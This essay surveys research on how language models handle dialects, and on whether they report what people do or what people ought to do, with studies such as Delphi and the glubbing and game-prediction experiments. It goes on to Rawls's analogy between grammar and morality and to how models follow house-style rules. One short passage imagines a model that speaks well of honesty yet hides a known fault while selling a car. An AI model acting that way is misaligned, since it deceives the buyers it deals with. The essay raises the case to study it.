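Ugwuanyi also discusses what the linguist Christian Mair calls a "standardisation paradox". Chatbots may make English more uniform by favouring standard forms, but their training text and the people who rate their answers also expose them to many kinds of English. This exposure hasn't yet made them reliable at imitating those varieties. When a researcher asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different variety.

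### What users want

All this may mean that models enforce a prestige norm on people whose usage follows other norms. The clearest examples come from writing aids. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) found that AI assistance removed 71.5 percent of the phrases that speakers of various world Englishes use to manage politeness and rank. An Indian professional's "Kindly revert back" became "Please respond", which is shorter but less deferential. Nobody had misunderstood the original, so the change didn't make it clearer, and it may have made the writer sound abrupt to an Indian reader.

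The other reading is that people often want the standard form. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations in which they might use AI. They strongly preferred mainstream American English in formal situations and wanted more flexibility in casual ones. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used African American English did no better than those that used standard English, even among African American English speakers, though users preferred an African American voice when the chatbot spoke aloud. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which wasn't about dialect, writers preferred an AI version of their paragraph to their own in 63 percent of 4,503 cases.

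Preferences like these may reflect discrimination. Someone may want standard English because she expects employers to mark down African American English, just as the job applicant writes "whom" only to please an employer. A chatbot that refused to help her until employers stopped discriminating would be useless to her.

Somebody also has to decide which rules a writing aid includes. *Automating rule generation for grammar checkers* (2012) points out that developers who want a checker to impose a style guide can't expect to find ordinary text that already follows it. Smith and colleagues accept that a shared standard can help people understand each other and deal with institutions, but note that the burden has fallen mostly on speakers of other varieties. They conclude that no single behaviour is right for every chatbot and object that a few companies now make the choice for everyone.

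The two readings conflict less if we consider the style of a model's replies, their accuracy, and its edits to a user's text separately. Replying in standard English is a reasonable default, especially when imitations turn into caricature, and a user who dislikes it can ask for something else. Giving a less accurate answer because the question was in Indian English can't be defended this way, because no user wants that. Editing is the hardest case because "Kindly revert back" may be right for a manager in Delhi and wrong for a client in Chicago, and the text alone may not show which of them will read it. The user can tell the model to leave such phrases alone, but in the experiment an instruction to preserve them reduced the losses by only 29 percent.

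## Do models describe how people behave or how people should behave?

A researcher who wanted to know how professionals in Delhi write emails would learn little from a chatbot that changed "Kindly revert back" to "Please respond". The same problem comes up with other kinds of behavior. If someone asks a chatbot how many hours of television a person watches in a day, the answer might be close to the average or to what a doctor would recommend. Some social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, so they need to know whether the models' answers reflect what people do or what people should do.

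### A moral score from word statistics

Early work looked for moral judgments in a model that nobody had trained to give them. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and recorded the list of numbers BERT used to represent each question. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these lists varied most. Good acts lay towards one end of this direction and bad acts towards the other, so the position of any new phrase could serve as its moral score. "Kill people" had the most extreme score, −1, at the bottom of the scale.

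These scores correlated with the opinions of two groups, one of 29 students and one recruited online. The students' answers depended on context, such as whether "killing" referred to time or people, and BERT's scores also changed with the words around the verb. However, the scores for having a gun stayed low even with "to defend myself" added.

The researchers' choices helped produce this result. They picked verbs that earlier work had rated as very good, very bad or in between, so it isn't surprising that the largest difference among them was a moral one, though it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The method also can't tell which end of the direction is the good end, because the mathematics works equally well with every sign reversed. Schramowski and colleagues claim only that BERT reflects the norms of whoever wrote its training text, and they say that nobody should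 use it for moral advice. Their scores support a descriptive claim about norms, much as a count of usage guides does.

### Delphi's verdicts

Later in 2021, Jiang and colleagues' *Can Machines Learn Morality?* presented Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of short descriptions of situations, each paired with people's judgments. A user could type almost anything and get back a verdict such as "It's bad" or "you shouldn't".

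In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to nearly every part of the Delphi project. Much of the material came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and the crowd workers who labelled the source collections were mostly white and American. Some of the judgments were about prudence rather than morality, such as Delphi's response of "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy.

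Their main objection was that Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of "descriptive ethics" when its answers were normative. A verdict has to choose one side, even where a survey could report that people disagree. If 60 percent of the people asked call an act rude and 40 percent call it fine, a model that always gives the most probable answer will call it rude every time, and the user won't learn that 40 percent disagreed.

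Talat and colleagues go further and argue that any model that generates moral judgments creates and reinforces norms. That seems too strong if the model says whose judgments it is reporting. "Most of the Americans we asked think this is rude" is a descriptive claim, and one can check it. Talat and colleagues accept that a model like Delphi, if it worked well, could estimate how a poll of its annotators would turn out. Delphi's answers left out the poll and kept only the verdict. (Whether a majority opinion could ever make an act wrong is a separate question, which belongs to moral philosophy.)

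### An invented hobby

Someone who asks Delphi a question knows that the answer will be a moral judgment, but a model might also apply a standard of how people should behave, without saying so, when it answers a factual question. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* by asking models for three numbers in separate conversations. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply the number of hours a person watches. They call the third answer a sample. If models only described people, the samples should fall above and below the average without favouring the side nearer the ideal.

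Their measure of the lean towards the ideal is

α = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*)

where *A* is the average, *I* the ideal and *S* the sample. The sign term is +1 if the ideal is below the average and −1 if it is above, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours of television, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, which makes α 0.11. Dividing by the distance between average and ideal, 1.51, shows that the sample had moved about 7 percent of the way. In an earlier experiment on people by Adam Bear and colleagues, the corresponding numbers were 3.38, 1.63 and 2.87, a move of 29 percent. So people lean towards the ideal too when they say the first number that comes to mind.

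A model's training text is full of both facts and advice about television, which makes such answers hard to interpret. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and attached a grade from A+ to D− to each. In one version the people who glubbed most got the best grades, in another those who glubbed least did, and in a third those closest to the average did. GPT-4 then had to report the average or pick a sample number. These are the means over 100 runs:

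| Who got the best grades | Reported average | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Those who glubbed most | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Those who glubbed least | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Those near the average | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The reported averages are almost exactly right, so GPT-4 hadn't misread the list. But its samples shifted towards the values with better grades, with an α of 1.78 in the first row and 8.49 in the second. When the researchers assigned the grades at random, the samples didn't shift significantly. Telling GPT-4 to make sure its number followed the distribution didn't remove the effect.

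The wording may partly explain the much larger shift in the second row. That prompt said glubbing was safe for a few minutes a week and doctors warned of serious risks beyond that, while the first prompt said doctors advised as much glubbing as possible. "Pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours" may also sound like a request for a good example when it follows a list of grades.

Other models were less consistent. When low numbers got the best grades, Mixtral's samples averaged 46.86, against a reported average of 45.17. The paper correctly lists this difference as statistically significant, but the samples had moved away from the ideal.

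### Three calories a day

Sivaprasad and colleagues then tested 15 models on 500 real concepts from ten areas of life, such as health, schools, city statistics and travel (*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, final version 2025). GPT-4 gave usable answers in which the average and the ideal differed for 444 of the concepts. Its sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of these, or 68 percent, compared with about half expected by chance.

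Base models showed the same tendency, and further training strengthened it. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side for Meta's Llama models:

| Model | Base | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

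If these figures mean what they seem to mean, models pick up ideals from ordinary text, and training on approved answers adds to them. But the measure has a serious weakness. In the April 2025 revision of the paper, GPT-4 gives 2,400 as the average number of calories a person eats in a day, 2,000 as the ideal, and 3.7 as its sample. This counts as a move towards the ideal because 3.7 and 2,000 are both below 2,400. On the normalized measure, the move is six times the distance from the average to the ideal.

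That answer was not unusual. When the researchers set the temperature to zero for a set of 40 concepts, all of GPT-4's samples were between 2 and 4, whether the question was about calories, text messages or the percentage of students who cheat in exams. Seven of the 40 concepts have the same average and ideal. For the other 33, a program that printed "3" for every question would land on the ideal side of the average 24 times, or 73 percent of the time. By this measure, it would appear to have a stronger sense of the ideal than GPT-4 had on the larger set.

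The program would do so well because the list is full of bad habits. By GPT-4's estimate, people tell more than three lies a week, and ideally they would tell none, so any small number counts as a pull towards the ideal. A score of 68 percent isn't good evidence of such a pull when a constant answer can beat it, though this doesn't show that the result for all 500 concepts is an artefact. The same problem weakens the paper's conclusion that GPT-4's values differ from ours, which Sivaprasad and colleagues inferred from finding almost no correlation between how far people and GPT-4 leaned towards the ideal on each concept. A sample of 3.7 calories isn't good evidence of what GPT-4 values. When asked directly, it gave an ideal of 2,000 calories, close to the 1,900 given by people in Bear's experiment.

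The same paper has better evidence in two places where the answers made sense. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal, which usually meant a faster recovery. A planner who used these estimates could run short of hospital beds. Some of the differences could be due to rounding, though. For several conditions, the average was 12.5 weeks and both the ideal and the estimate were 12.

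The other test used short descriptions, such as one of a high-school teacher who gives exciting demonstrations, grades work remarkably fast and inspires every student. On a scale from 0 to 7, GPT-4 rated her 1 for how average she was, 7 for how ideal, and 6.5 for how *prototypical*. For 39 of 46 descriptions across eight concepts, the combined rating for how good or typical an example was fell on the ideal side of the rating for how average it was. Earlier experiments by Bear and Joshua Knobe had found that people's idea of a normal teacher or a normal grandmother also mixes the common with the good. A model that learned English from such people could learn the same mixture.

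### Predicting what players do

A more direct test of whether a model describes people is to have it predict what particular people did. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. Each model read the record of a game up to the point where a human player had to decide, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject".

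The players had made 10,050 decisions in games that lasted several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players split a sum that loses value with every round of delay. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even if the product is bad. The third game was a negotiation over a price, and the rest were repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

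For each pair of models, the winner was the one whose probabilities correlated better with what the players did. The researchers then ran the same contest on games that people play only once and on choices between two lotteries:

| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
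| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were much better at predicting people who had a history with each other, and aligned models were better at predicting single decisions. The win counts make the difference look a little more decisive than it was. Shapira and colleagues left out about half of the possible comparisons in the repeated games, because either a model put too little probability on the allowed answers or both models predicted badly. Many of the models are also closely related, with Alibaba's Qwen family supplying 97 of the 235 comparisons. But the result held when the researchers changed the cut-offs, and aligned models did not consistently predict better in any model family.

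To test whether the aligned models had misunderstood the task and were giving advice, the researchers told them to predict what a human would do. The base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Asking for a selfish player also made little difference. Giving both kinds of model the same format, whether plain text or chat, reduced the base models' lead to about 5 to 1.

The pattern also appears within single games. In bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, before the players had any history, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also went from leading to trailing in negotiation and persuasion, although their first-round leads there (39 to 33 and 30 to 23) were small enough to be due to chance.

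Shapira and colleagues think that history matters because people reciprocate, retaliate and remember who cheated them. But they don't rule out that a base model may simply be better at continuing a pattern. From the second round on, the record usually includes the player's own earlier decisions, and someone who has turned down three offers will probably turn down a fourth. The players were also facing language models, mostly without being told, so the study measures how humans treat language model opponents.

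### How approval could change a prediction

Training on approval could plausibly cause such a difference. Besides rewarding approved answers, developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from the base model. In theory, the best a model can do under these two pressures is to give each answer *x* the probability

π\*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Here π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability for the answer *x*, *r*(*x*) is the answer's approval score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

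Suppose a base model predicts that 60 percent of players will accept a stingy offer and 40 percent will reject it in anger. If the approval score is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by *e*², or about 7.4. The trained model predicts that about 92 percent of players will accept, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

Approval training can favour a rare usage, whereas lowering the temperature favours whatever is common. If writers use "whom" in 30 percent of the places where the rule requires it, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the model's rate to 16 percent, but applying the approval from the last example to "whom" would instead raise it to 76 percent. Approval training is therefore one way for a model to follow a living rule that most of its sources break.

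The explanation needs one more step to fit the results, because Shapira and colleagues scored the models by correlation, which measures whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices. A model that overestimates everyone's cooperation can still score well. Suppose people cooperate 80 percent of the time after a partner has cooperated and 30 percent of the time after a betrayal. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 in both cases gives 97 and 76 percent. Those figures are far too high, but the model still predicts less cooperation after a betrayal, so its correlation would barely fall. For the correlation to collapse, training would have to raise predicted cooperation most where people are least forgiving, so that both predictions ended up near 97 percent.

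That could easily happen, since few raters would reward a chatbot for recommending revenge. But the experiment didn't measure what the raters had approved of. The aligned models had usually also been trained to imitate written examples of good answers, so comparing them with base models can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The extra training probably didn't just damage the models, because the aligned ones predicted single decisions better.

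### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues conclude that aligned models have a "normative bias", but they use "normative" in two senses that can be opposites. Sometimes it means what people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and sometimes it means the game-theoretic solution for a player who wants the highest payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. This makes mutual defection the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Most people would still think better of a player who cooperated.

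Aligned models should predict more cooperation than base models if alignment taught them what people approve of, and more defection if it taught them the textbook solution. Aligned models beat base models 57 to 14 on one-shot games of this type, but that count doesn't show whether their predictions had moved towards cooperation or defection. Across all the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions correlated more closely with the Nash equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28), and people's choices correlated with it more closely still (0.62). These correlations favour the textbook explanation, at least for games that people play once.

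The lotteries support the same conclusion. One problem offers a choice between a 60 percent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80 percent chance of $7 (otherwise $1). The first is worth $6.80 on average and the second $5.80, so the first is the textbook choice. But nobody thinks that choosing the second is unfair or antisocial. A model would do better here by reading the problem carefully and doing the arithmetic, but not by learning which conduct people approve of.

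Later training therefore probably makes models better at working out single decisions, which helps wherever people roughly follow the textbook. Something probably also makes them worse at following a relationship between two players as it develops, and approval is a plausible cause. The history of grammar has a similar pair of norms, and a speaker can satisfy one while violating the other. Lowth's rule that two negatives cancel out was worked out on paper, while the newspapers that attacked *Webster's Third* over "ain't" were expressing disapproval.

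### Knowing the figures and not using them

In the glubbing experiment, GPT-4 correctly reported that the people on the list averaged 45 hours, but the samples it picked averaged 36.5. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that this kind of gap is general among models trained to follow instructions and traces it to that training. The gap already appears in the probabilities the models compute, before a program picks any words.

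This is a problem for anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for the public. Suppose 60 percent of voters support a policy, and a model gives that figure when asked. A researcher who asks the model 1,000 times to answer as a single voter may get "yes" nearly every time and report almost unanimous support. The same paper cites earlier studies in which simulated populations varied less than real ones and the differences between groups shrank. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) likewise concludes that alignment reduces the diversity of models' concepts.

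A fault in sampling might also explain the calorie answers better than a pull towards an ideal. GPT-4 gave sensible figures for both the average and the ideal, but its sample was close to neither. The same fault could explain part of the result with games, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer in every situation will predict people badly, whether or not anyone approves of that answer.

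These are gaps between what a model reports about people and what it produces when it imitates them. A separate gap could exist between a model's stated values and its choices. To test for one, a researcher might ask a model whether a seller should mention a known fault, and then have it sell a faulty car. In the closest study so far, Watson and colleagues found that models used "they" more when the prompt mentioned the choice of pronoun. Similarly, a model could give a good answer when asked about honesty but behave differently when selling the car.

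Verbalized sampling is a workaround for the simulated poll. The researcher asks the model to state the probability of each answer, then samples answers according to those probabilities. In the glubbing experiment, the figure GPT-4 stated was the accurate one. But the method relies on the model's description of people, and if approval has biased that description too, the poll will still make voters look more virtuous than they are.

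## Can moral standards be drawn from practice as grammar is?

At most, a model like Delphi could offer a perfectly accurate poll of moral opinion. That would show what people think is right, but they could still be mistaken. This worry hardly arises for grammar, since it would be strange to insist that a sentence might be ungrammatical if every English speaker accepted it after thinking it over. Yet John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* compares the two subjects, and philosophers have argued ever since about how far the comparison holds.

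### Rawls's comparison

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls starts from the fact that nearly everyone grows up able to judge things just or unjust and to give reasons. People can do this for an unlimited number of cases, so a list of their past judgments wouldn't describe the ability. Rawls wanted principles that, together with knowledge of the facts, would lead to the judgments people make, for the reasons they give.

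Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a speaker's sense of grammaticality. Linguists had needed principles far more complicated than any that speakers could state, and Rawls expected the same of justice. A child who has never heard of subject-verb agreement may notice that "the key are" sounds wrong. Likewise, a child can object when the referee's son gets an extra turn, though the child probably has no theory of fairness.

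Rawls counted only what he called considered judgments as evidence, setting aside those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Pullum similarly relies on undistracted speakers, but self-interest hardly matters in grammar because people rarely gain from judging a sentence grammatical or ungrammatical. In ethics, Rawls's filter could exclude many judgments because, as Prevett (1990) points out in *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics*, moral judgments affect our interests, our self-esteem and our sense of security.

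### Reflective equilibrium

Even considered judgments can conflict with each other or with a principle that seems obviously right. Rawls proposed adjusting both judgments and principles until they fit.

Suppose Maria believes that people must always keep their promises. She also thinks that a doctor may miss a lunch date to treat an injured stranger, so she changes her principle to allow for emergencies. Later she decides that she needn't repay a loan from an uncle who has died, although she promised to repay his estate. Her principle requires her to pay. She realises that she would think differently if the estate owed her money, so this time she keeps the principle and gives up the judgment.

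Maria reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree and she knows which principles her judgments rest on. A new case could upset this equilibrium. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail, 2011) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them and the inferences we accept to fit each other. Pullum recommends much the same for grammar, whereas Lowth mostly adjusted usage to fit his rules, as when he corrected Shakespeare.

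The procedure lets people discard some of their judgments as errors. Rawls thought they would do this most readily if they could explain how they had gone wrong, as Maria can. Some judgments are much harder to give up. He was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, so he would have distrusted any theory that allowed them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes, even these "fixed points" remain open to revision.

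An obvious objection is that someone who starts with prejudices could end up with very consistent ones. This is a serious problem for narrow reflective equilibrium, in which people consider only principles that already come close to matching their judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them, which may radically change their sense of justice. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it, because nobody can examine every possible theory.

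### Where the methods part

Linguists also persuade people to change their minds about what is grammatical. Prevett gives two strings that English speakers often reject, "buffalo buffalo buffalo" and "the horse raced past the barn fell". A linguist can point out that the first has the same structure as "men admire women", and that the second is built like "the dog dragged by the collar bit its owner" and means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Many people then accept both.

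In *On some methods of ethics and linguistics* (1996, first published in 1980), Daniels argues that ethics requires a different kind of revision from linguistics. Describing what a speaker knows may be the main task of a theory of syntax, but moral philosophers also have to choose between competing moral views. According to Prevett, Daniels held that a linguist may overrule speakers only when their judgment fails to reflect their own knowledge of the language, perhaps because the sentence overloaded their memory. In ethics, one can overrule even a judgment that accurately reflects a person's moral outlook, by arguing that the outlook is wrong.

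Daniels accepted the comparison with syntax for narrow equilibrium but rejected it for wide equilibrium. He thought reaching wide equilibrium was more like choosing between rival systems of logic, which we wouldn't do by surveying how people reason. Rawls had already noticed the difference. In a passage from the first edition that Prevett quotes, he wrote that he didn't expect a linguistic theory to change our sense of correct grammar very much, but he called moral philosophy "Socratic" because learning our own principles may make us want to change our judgments. The revised edition omits this passage.

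Daniels was partly answering critics such as R. M. Hare, who had complained that a theory tested against people's moral judgments can only be anthropology. Prevett replies that judgments can be evidence for something other than the people who make them. Astronomers rely on observations, but their theories are about stars, not observers. Her reply shows that moral theories needn't be about opinion, but not that moral opinions are good evidence. Judgments about language are better evidence in this respect. People can be badly mistaken about justice and still manage everyday life, but, as Prevett herself says, they could hardly speak their language if they were very mistaken about which sentences belong to it.

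Mikhail objects instead that Daniels changed the subject. Rawls described both kinds of equilibrium as ways of studying "an aspect of human psychology", while Daniels defined the wide kind so that it wasn't about psychology and then concluded that it didn't resemble linguistics. Mikhail thinks the same principles could both describe our sense of justice and be justified. But he adds that Rawls required moral principles to be ones it would be rational to choose, which linguists don't require of grammar.

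Rawls tested principles of justice by asking whether people would choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or position in society. Rules of grammar don't have to pass a test like this. Putting adjectives before nouns is a rule of English even if the order is arbitrary.

### A moral grammar

Mikhail developed the psychological side of the comparison in *Elements of Moral Cognition*. He asks whether people are born with a moral grammar that makes them analyse actions as automatically as they analyse speech. His best-known evidence comes from the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the tram and condemn pushing the man, though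 many can't say what principle separates the two. Mikhail suggests that they unconsciously distinguish a death that serves as a means from one that is a side effect.

The hypothesis is controversial. Martin, in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, argues that, given recent experiments, either people lack the innate rules and concepts that the hypothesis attributes to them, or the hypothesis is the wrong account of moral thinking altogether. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* is more sympathetic and treats the analogy as a useful guide to research even if it turns out to be weak.

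If Mikhail is right, a learner could infer some unstated moral principles from people's judgments, much as a child infers rules of grammar that nobody can put into words. But these principles would only describe how people judge. If they gave a neighbour's life more weight than a stranger's, they would explain why people favour their neighbours, but we would still have to ask whether people should.

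### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. In Prevett's modern version, no consistent set of non-moral statements entails a moral one. For example, "Everyone in this town keeps promises" doesn't entail "You ought to keep yours". Any argument from the first to the second needs a moral premise, such as that people ought to do what their neighbours expect.

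The same gap exists in grammar. Everyone says "the key is", but it doesn't follow that you ought to say it. The missing premise is easy to supply, because most English speakers want others to take them as speaking the language normally. Anyone who doesn't want that can ignore the rule, as Pullum's prisoner does when he makes deliberate mistakes. Pullum is inclined to think that some moral claims are objectively true, and he compares morality with grammar only in that both give people reasons to act. "Colour adjectives follow the noun in French" gives someone who wants to speak normal French a reason to put them there, and "torturing children is wrong" gives a reason not to torture them.

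The second reason doesn't seem to depend on what anyone wants. A torturer can't escape it by saying he doesn't want to take part in our morality. Hume's gap is therefore a bigger problem for ethics than for grammar. Grammar needs only a premise about what the speaker is trying to do, but a moral conclusion seems to need one that applies to people whatever they are trying to do.

### When everyone is wrong

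The King James Bible uses "ye" as the subject and "you" as the object in "Ye shall know the truth, and the truth shall make you free." That distinction was already old-fashioned when the translation appeared in 1611, because many English speakers had begun to use "you" for both. The first people to do so were presumably making a mistake, like the one LawProse finds in "between you and I". But the new form became correct once everyone had adopted it, and nobody now thinks that all English speakers are using the wrong pronoun.

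Slavery seems to be a case where moral standards differ from grammar. Rawls saw no contradiction in supposing that a slave or caste society could apply its rules evenly and consistently. Its members might also agree about what counted as a violation. An observer could write down these rules as a linguist writes down the grammar of a dialect, and the society would still be unjust. If general acceptance made a practice right, as it makes a form grammatical, slavery would have been right wherever people generally accepted it. It wasn't, so general acceptance doesn't make a practice right.

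The parallel with grammar fails even if, as one might object, no real society has ever agreed on slavery, because the enslaved people didn't. Those who describe a slave society as unanimous have usually not counted them. Linguists face a milder form of this problem when they decide whose speech defines the standard variety. But we can imagine a society that had taught even its slaves to approve of their condition, and most of us would think that society worse for it.

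The example also weakens Prevett's case for trusting moral opinion. She suggests that long-lasting moral norms probably contain a good deal of truth, since very unequal societies tend to be unstable and people would learn over time which rules hold a society together. But Roman slavery lasted for centuries, so a norm's durability is weak evidence that it is just, at least where one group can suppress another.

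Conventionalists, who think that morality consists of the standards a group has adopted, can accept the parallel with grammar. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that it makes sense to say someone ought to do something only in relation to an agreement that the person shares. A conventionalist can still condemn Roman slavery by modern standards, just as we can say that "ye" is wrong in modern English. Reformers are harder to account for. The first speaker to use "you" as a subject was making a mistake by the standards of the time, and it does no harm to say so. But a conventionalist apparently also has to say that the first person in a slave society to call slavery wrong was mistaken by the standards of the time.

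Michael Walzer proposed a solution to this problem in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). He thought that critics mostly appeal to values their society already professes, so they can be right even by local standards. The history of abolition provides good evidence for this. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by citing the Golden Rule, which their Christian neighbours already accepted. In 1852, Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience celebrating American independence whether the principles of the Declaration of Independence extended to him.

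Like Lowth when he corrected Addison's "who", these critics took a standard from one part of their society's practice and applied it to the rest. They also faced the same difficulty, since practice offers more than one pattern to extend. Slaveholders quoted the Bible too, and they appealed to the right to property, which Americans also professed. Walzer's account explains how critics could find their standard in their own society, but not why Douglass's reading of American principles was better than a slaveholder's. For that we need an argument about slavery itself. Rawls would have asked whether anyone would choose a slave society without knowing whether they would be a slave or a master.

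### Saying "who" and eating pork

Nearly everyone says "Who did you give it to?", and some people condemn it. In many countries, most people eat pork from intensive farms, and some people condemn that as cruel to the pigs. (Religious objections would need separate treatment.) A learner could study three kinds of records about each practice.

A record of what people do would show how common each practice is and where people avoid it. That is strong evidence about whether "who" is correct in place of "whom", particularly if careful writers use it when they have time to revise. But it shows little about whether eating pork is wrong. People may eat pork because they think it is fine, because they have never thought about it, or because they enjoy it despite thinking it is wrong.

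A record of criticism would help the learner distinguish people who break a norm they accept from people who don't accept it. Someone who orders pork and then apologises to a vegetarian friend seems to accept the norm, while someone who laughs at the friend doesn't. The learner could work out which groups have a norm against eating pork, just as it could find out that barristers correct "who" to "whom". Little would then remain to discover about the grammar, since "whom" is required among people who enforce it and optional elsewhere. But saying that eating pork is wrong among vegetarians and fine among everyone else would misrepresent the vegetarians' complaint, because they think everyone else should stop.

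A record of reasons would include the vegetarians' argument that pigs suffer on these farms and that people can eat well without them. The learner could check the factual parts. It might also notice that most pork eaters think it wrong to make a dog suffer for a minor pleasure. If they apply that principle to pigs, it conflicts with their judgment that buying cheap pork is fine. They could give up the principle, find a relevant difference between dogs and pigs, or give up the judgment. Rawls's filter gives some reason to doubt the judgment, since people who enjoy pork benefit from it. But the filter doesn't show that the judgment is false, because a judgment that suits us may still be true.

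The record of reasons can therefore support the conclusion that anyone who accepts the principle and can't find a relevant difference should stop buying the pork. Most people profess the principle, but that doesn't establish that it is true.

Reasons play a smaller part in the dispute about "who" than in the dispute about eating pigs. Lowth had a respectable argument for "whom", based on the pattern of "him". But if every editor and barrister stopped using "whom", "who" would be correct, even though his argument would be as good as before. The case against eating pigs would remain as strong or as weak as it is now even if every vegetarian gave it up, because the pigs would suffer just as much.

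## When do instructions and style guides override a model's habits?

The rule about "whom" would lapse if people stopped following it, but a newspaper's ban on the serial comma is a different kind of norm. The serial comma is the one before "and" or "or" at the end of a list, so a paper that bans it prints "bread, cheese and wine" instead of "bread, cheese, and wine". The ban is part of the paper's house style, a set of norms that a publication chooses for itself, so it would stay in force even if every reader and every other publisher used the comma.

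A language model can't infer a house style's rules from general usage. It has to get them from its instructions and follow them even when they conflict with habits it acquired in training, such as defaulting to standard English.

### One comma in a long draft

Suppose a magazine that bans the serial comma gives a model a long draft containing 200 lists, nearly all with that comma, and tells it to apply the ban. The model first has to represent the rule correctly. The ban covers only the comma before the last item in a list of three or more. Deleting every comma before "and" would also remove the one in "The council approved the budget, and the mayor signed it", which joins two clauses, and the one before "and" in "My brother, who lives in Leeds, and his wife", which closes an aside.

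A model told to omit the serial comma has to notice where the rule applies. Lists are easy to miss when their items are long, and some lists are exempt, such as the book title *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which keeps its comma. Many house styles also allow the comma where a sentence would be ambiguous without it. "She thanked her brothers, Tom and Luis" could be about two people or four, so a model that deletes the last comma from "her brothers, Tom, and Luis" may change who was thanked.

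Finally, the model has to write a form that it would otherwise seldom choose. Suppose it normally uses the serial comma in 80 percent of lists, so that the odds of leaving it out are 1 to 4. If the instruction multiplies those odds by 400, they become 100 to 1, and the model gets about one list in 101 wrong. The chance that it gets all *n* lists right is

(100/101)^*n*

which is 82 percent for a draft with 20 lists but only 14 percent for one with 200. A human copy editor who missed two commas in a long draft would be doing quite well, but somebody would still have to find them.

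Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would turn odds of 100 to 1 into 10,000 to 1 and raise the chance of a draft with no errors in 200 lists to 98 percent. But in any sentence where the comma was still the likelier choice, it would make the comma even more likely.

### Rules that a program can check

A simple search can find every comma before "and", but it can't distinguish a list from a pair of clauses. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by testing rules that a short program can check. The best-known test, IFEval, dates from 2023. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as about 540 instructions with 25 kinds of constraint, such as length limits or rules about capital letters.

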